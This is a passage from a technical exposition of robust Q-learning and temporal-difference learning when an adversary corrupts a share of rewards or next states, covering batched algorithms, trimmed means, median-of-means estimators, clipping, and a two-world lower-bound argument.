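A second version needs no advance bounds on the rewards. It replaces them in the threshold with tᵖ, a power of the time step with p at least 1. Because tᵖ grows without limit, it eventually exceeds the unknown true bound. If that bound is 1,000 and p = 5, this takes four steps. The proof is harder because the only bound on the table that holds in every run now grows like Tᵖ, which makes the usual Azuma–Hoeffding inequality useless. Maity and Mitra instead use a refinement that Shamir and Spencer proved in 1987 for a problem about random graphs, which combines a large bound that always holds with a small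 one that holds with high probability.

To handle a single continuous path, the learner uses only every τ-th sample, so that the samples it keeps are almost independent. The gap τ is the mixing time multiplied by a logarithmic factor. With T = 1,000,000 and δ = 5%, this factor is 26, so if the mixing time is 10 steps, the learner uses one sample in 260. The noise term grows by a factor of √τ, but the corruption term stays the same.

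### Batches and the rarest pair

The algorithm in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, from July 2026, removes λ from the corruption term when only rewards are false. Maity and Mitra divide the run into batches and keep the table fixed during each one. At the end of a batch, the learner calculates a trimmed mean of the rewards for every pair and a clipped average of the next-state values, then updates the whole table once. The number of updates is 2 log T/(1−γ), or 277 for a million steps with γ = 0.9. The corruption term for false rewards falls to order

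σ√ε / (1−γ)

and the noise term now grows only in proportion to 1/√λ. Each batch has to be long enough for the learner to visit every pair many times. With 250 equally frequent pairs, γ = 0.9 and δ = 5%, the theorem requires about 180 million steps in total.

If the adversary also falsifies a share ε′ of the next states, the bound has another term of order ε′/(1−γ)². This term scales with ε′ rather than √ε′ because the next-state values lie in a known range, whose width contributes the extra factor of 1/(1−γ).

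Maity and Mitra credit the disappearance of λ to batching, which makes each update less noisy. But the factor may have come from the earlier proof rather than the algorithm. That proof adds up possible reward errors from every time step, although a pair's entry changes only when the learner visits that pair. Zhang and colleagues' bound for limited reward changes holds however rarely the learner visits some pairs. It implies that the table ends up within b/(1−γ) of Q* if the reward estimates stay within b of the true means and the step sizes shrink in the usual way.

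Rarely visited state-action pairs become vulnerable if the adversary can choose when to attack. Under Huber contamination, about a fraction ε of the rewards for each pair is false, whether the pair is common or rare. An adversary that can pick which 1% of all steps to corrupt could falsify every reward for a pair that the learner visits in 1% of steps, and no estimator could then recover that pair's mean reward.

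### What each algorithm must know in advance

Each algorithm needs information that the designer may not have:

| Algorithm | Source of data | Corruption term | Required knowledge besides ε and T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous (2024) | Simulator | r̄√ε/(1−γ) | A bound on the rewards, or on their means and standard deviations |
| Asynchronous with reward bounds (2026) | Independently drawn states | σ√ε/(λ(1−γ)) | Bounds on the means and standard deviations; λ |
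| Asynchronous without reward bounds (2026) | Single path | σ√ε/(λ(1−γ)) | λ and the mixing time |
| Batched (July 2026), false rewards only | Independently drawn states | σ√ε/(1−γ) | Bounds on the means and standard deviations; λ |

Maity and Mitra note that the learner needs only an upper limit on ε, and the guarantee then holds with that limit in place of ε. A designer who assumes 4% when the true share is 1% doubles the corruption term. Underestimating the share is more dangerous, because false rewards may then reach the cut-offs.

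The learner can estimate λ from how often it has visited each pair, but Maity and Mitra know of no finite-time guarantee for a learner that tunes itself this way, even without corruption. They leave an algorithm that needs neither ε nor λ to future work.

The 2024 algorithm and the asynchronous ones also need more memory than ordinary Q-learning. They keep every reward they use, whereas ordinary Q-learning stores one number per state-action pair. The batched version can clear its records after each batch. Maity and Mitra suggest replacing the records with estimators that process one reward at a time and store only a short summary.

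### Robust temporal-difference learning

The same approach works for estimating the value of one fixed policy from features of the states. *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* (Maity and Mitra, 2025) introduces Robust-TD, which relies on the fact that rewards affect only one vector in the temporal-difference update. Robust-TD estimates each component of that vector with a median of means, which divides the samples into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. The number of groups is at least 12 times the expected number of false samples, so most groups contain none. The learner again uses only widely spaced samples and resets the estimate to zero if it exceeds a threshold. The mean square error has a noise term that shrinks like 1/T and a corruption term of order ε/(1−γ)², which corresponds to an error of order √ε/(1−γ) in the learned weights. The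 corruption term also grows with the number of features and with the inverse square of a quantity that is small when the learner rarely visits some states. Robust-TD requires ε, the mixing time, that quantity, and bounds on the means and standard deviations of the rewards.

### The error that no learner can remove

The corruption terms contain √ε because some of the damage can't be undone. Maity and Mitra prove that there is a constant c > 0 with the following property. For any method of estimating Q* from corrupted samples, and for any number of samples, there is an MDP with reward variance at most σ² and an adversary for which the error is at least

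c σ√ε / (1−γ)

with probability at least 1/4. This is true even if a simulator supplies samples for every state-action pair in every round.

Their proof compares two decision problems that look the same to the learner but have different values. One state with one action is enough to show the idea. The action always leads back to the same state, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01:

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
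| True reward | Always 0 | 10 with probability 1/99, otherwise 0 |
| False reward | 10 | 0 |
| Share of observed rewards equal to 10 | 0.01 | 0.99 × 1/99 = 0.01 |
| True mean reward | 0 | 0.101 |
| Q* | 0 | 1.01 |

In both worlds the learner sees a 10 in 1% of observations and a 0 in the rest, in no particular pattern. With enough data it can estimate the 1% to any precision, but it still can't tell whether the tens are genuine. Any value it reports is off by at least 0.505 in one of the two worlds. The midpoint, 0.505, has the smallest worst-case error because it is off by the same amount in both.

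The error matches the theorem. The genuine reward in World B has a standard deviation of almost exactly 1, so σ√ε/(1−γ) is 1, and the smallest guaranteed error is about half of that. In general, a reward of size σ/√ε that occurs with probability close to ε has a standard deviation of about σ and a mean of about σ√ε. An adversary can fake or hide such a reward completely, and the self-loop multiplies the resulting error by 1/(1−γ).

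The limits of two of the algorithms show what the repair does and doesn't achieve. The last column changes World A so that the adversary inserts 10,000 instead of 10:

| Learner | World A (Q* = 0) | World B (Q* = 1.01) | World A with false rewards of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Q-learning with the trimmed mean | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trimmed mean discards all the tens. Its estimate is correct in World A but off by 1.01 in World B, where ordinary Q-learning is off by only 0.01. Its advantage is that its error doesn't grow with the size of the false rewards.

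The same ambiguity can also make a learner choose the wrong action, as in the two loops with random rewards.

Maity and Mitra call their bounds near-optimal because the corruption terms scale with ε, σ and γ as the lower bound does. The constant factor can still be large, and they put the constant C in the asynchronous algorithm at about 100. With ε = 1% and σ = 1, the guaranteed bound on the error of a reward estimate is then at least 10, which allows an error of 100 in the value in the one-state problem. The trimmed mean's actual error in that problem is about 1.

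### Rewards without noise

The lower bound contains σ, so it disappears if the genuine reward for each state-action pair never varies. The median observation then equals R(s, a) as long as most observations are genuine, as in the two loops with constant rewards. Maity and Mitra point out that a learner using this median has the same guarantees as ordinary Q-learning without corruption, after a waiting period in which genuine rewards become the majority for every pair.

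The waiting period is short unless ε is close to one half. With ε = 30%, false rewards are a majority of 11 observations in about 8% of cases, but a majority of 101 observations in fewer than one case in 50,000.

The two worlds don't contradict this result, because the reward in World B is random. A learner that knows the genuine reward is constant can rule out World B and conclude that Q* is 0.

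Some noisy rewards also allow a much smaller error than σ√ε. Suppose the genuine rewards follow a bell curve, and 1% of all rewards are false and extremely large. Then 0.50/0.99 = 50.5% of the genuine rewards lie below the median of the observations, so the median is only about 0.013σ above the true mean, compared with σ√ε = 0.1σ. The lower bound holds for the worst reward distribution with a given variance, which has rare, large rewards like those in World B.

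### Rewards in a known range

If the genuine rewards lie in a known range, clipping the observations to that range and averaging them gives an error of order ε times the width of the range, plus noise. Maity and Mitra prove this by treating false and genuine observations separately. The false ones shift the average by at most their share times the width of the range. Clipping leaves the genuine ones unchanged, so they add only ordinary sampling noise.

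Maity and Mitra apply this result to next-state values, but it also holds for rewards. It qualifies the conjecture in their 2024 paper that an error of order r̄√ε is unavoidable when all genuine rewards lie between −r̄ and r̄. They base the conjecture on the one-state problem, where known lower bounds for estimating a mean are of order σ√ε, and substitute r̄ for σ.

The argument fails because the lower bound requires a rare reward of size about σ/√ε. With σ = r̄ and ε = 1%, that reward would be 10r̄, which is outside the permitted range. A rare reward can be at most 2r̄ above the most common one, so hiding it changes the mean by at most about 2r̄ε.

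A learner that knows r̄ can achieve an error of that order even against the strong adversary if it clips all rewards to the range and uses their running average in the update. At every time t, at most εt of the t rewards in the average are false, so they can shift it by at most 2r̄ε. In the long run, the error in the learned values is therefore at most 2r̄ε/(1−γ). The learner needs the full record because ordinary Q-learning gives more weight to recent rewards, and the strong adversary can push its error above this limit by corrupting them.

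Clipping is sometimes the worse choice. Suppose ε = 1%. If rewards can lie anywhere between 0 and 10 but have a standard deviation of only 0.1, clipping's error term, the width of the range times ε, is 0.1, while σ√ε is 0.01. If the rewards are instead 0 or 1 with equal probability, the standard deviation is 0.5, and clipping has the smaller error term, 0.01 compared with 0.05.

An error of order ε remains even when the range is known. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, we can replace every 10 in the two worlds with a 1. In World A the true reward is always 0 and the adversary inserts ones, and in World B the true reward is 1 with probability 1/99 and the adversary inserts zeros. With γ = 0.9, the correct values are 0 and 0.101. The observations still match and clipping doesn't change them, so every learner must be wrong by at least 0.05 in one of the two worlds.
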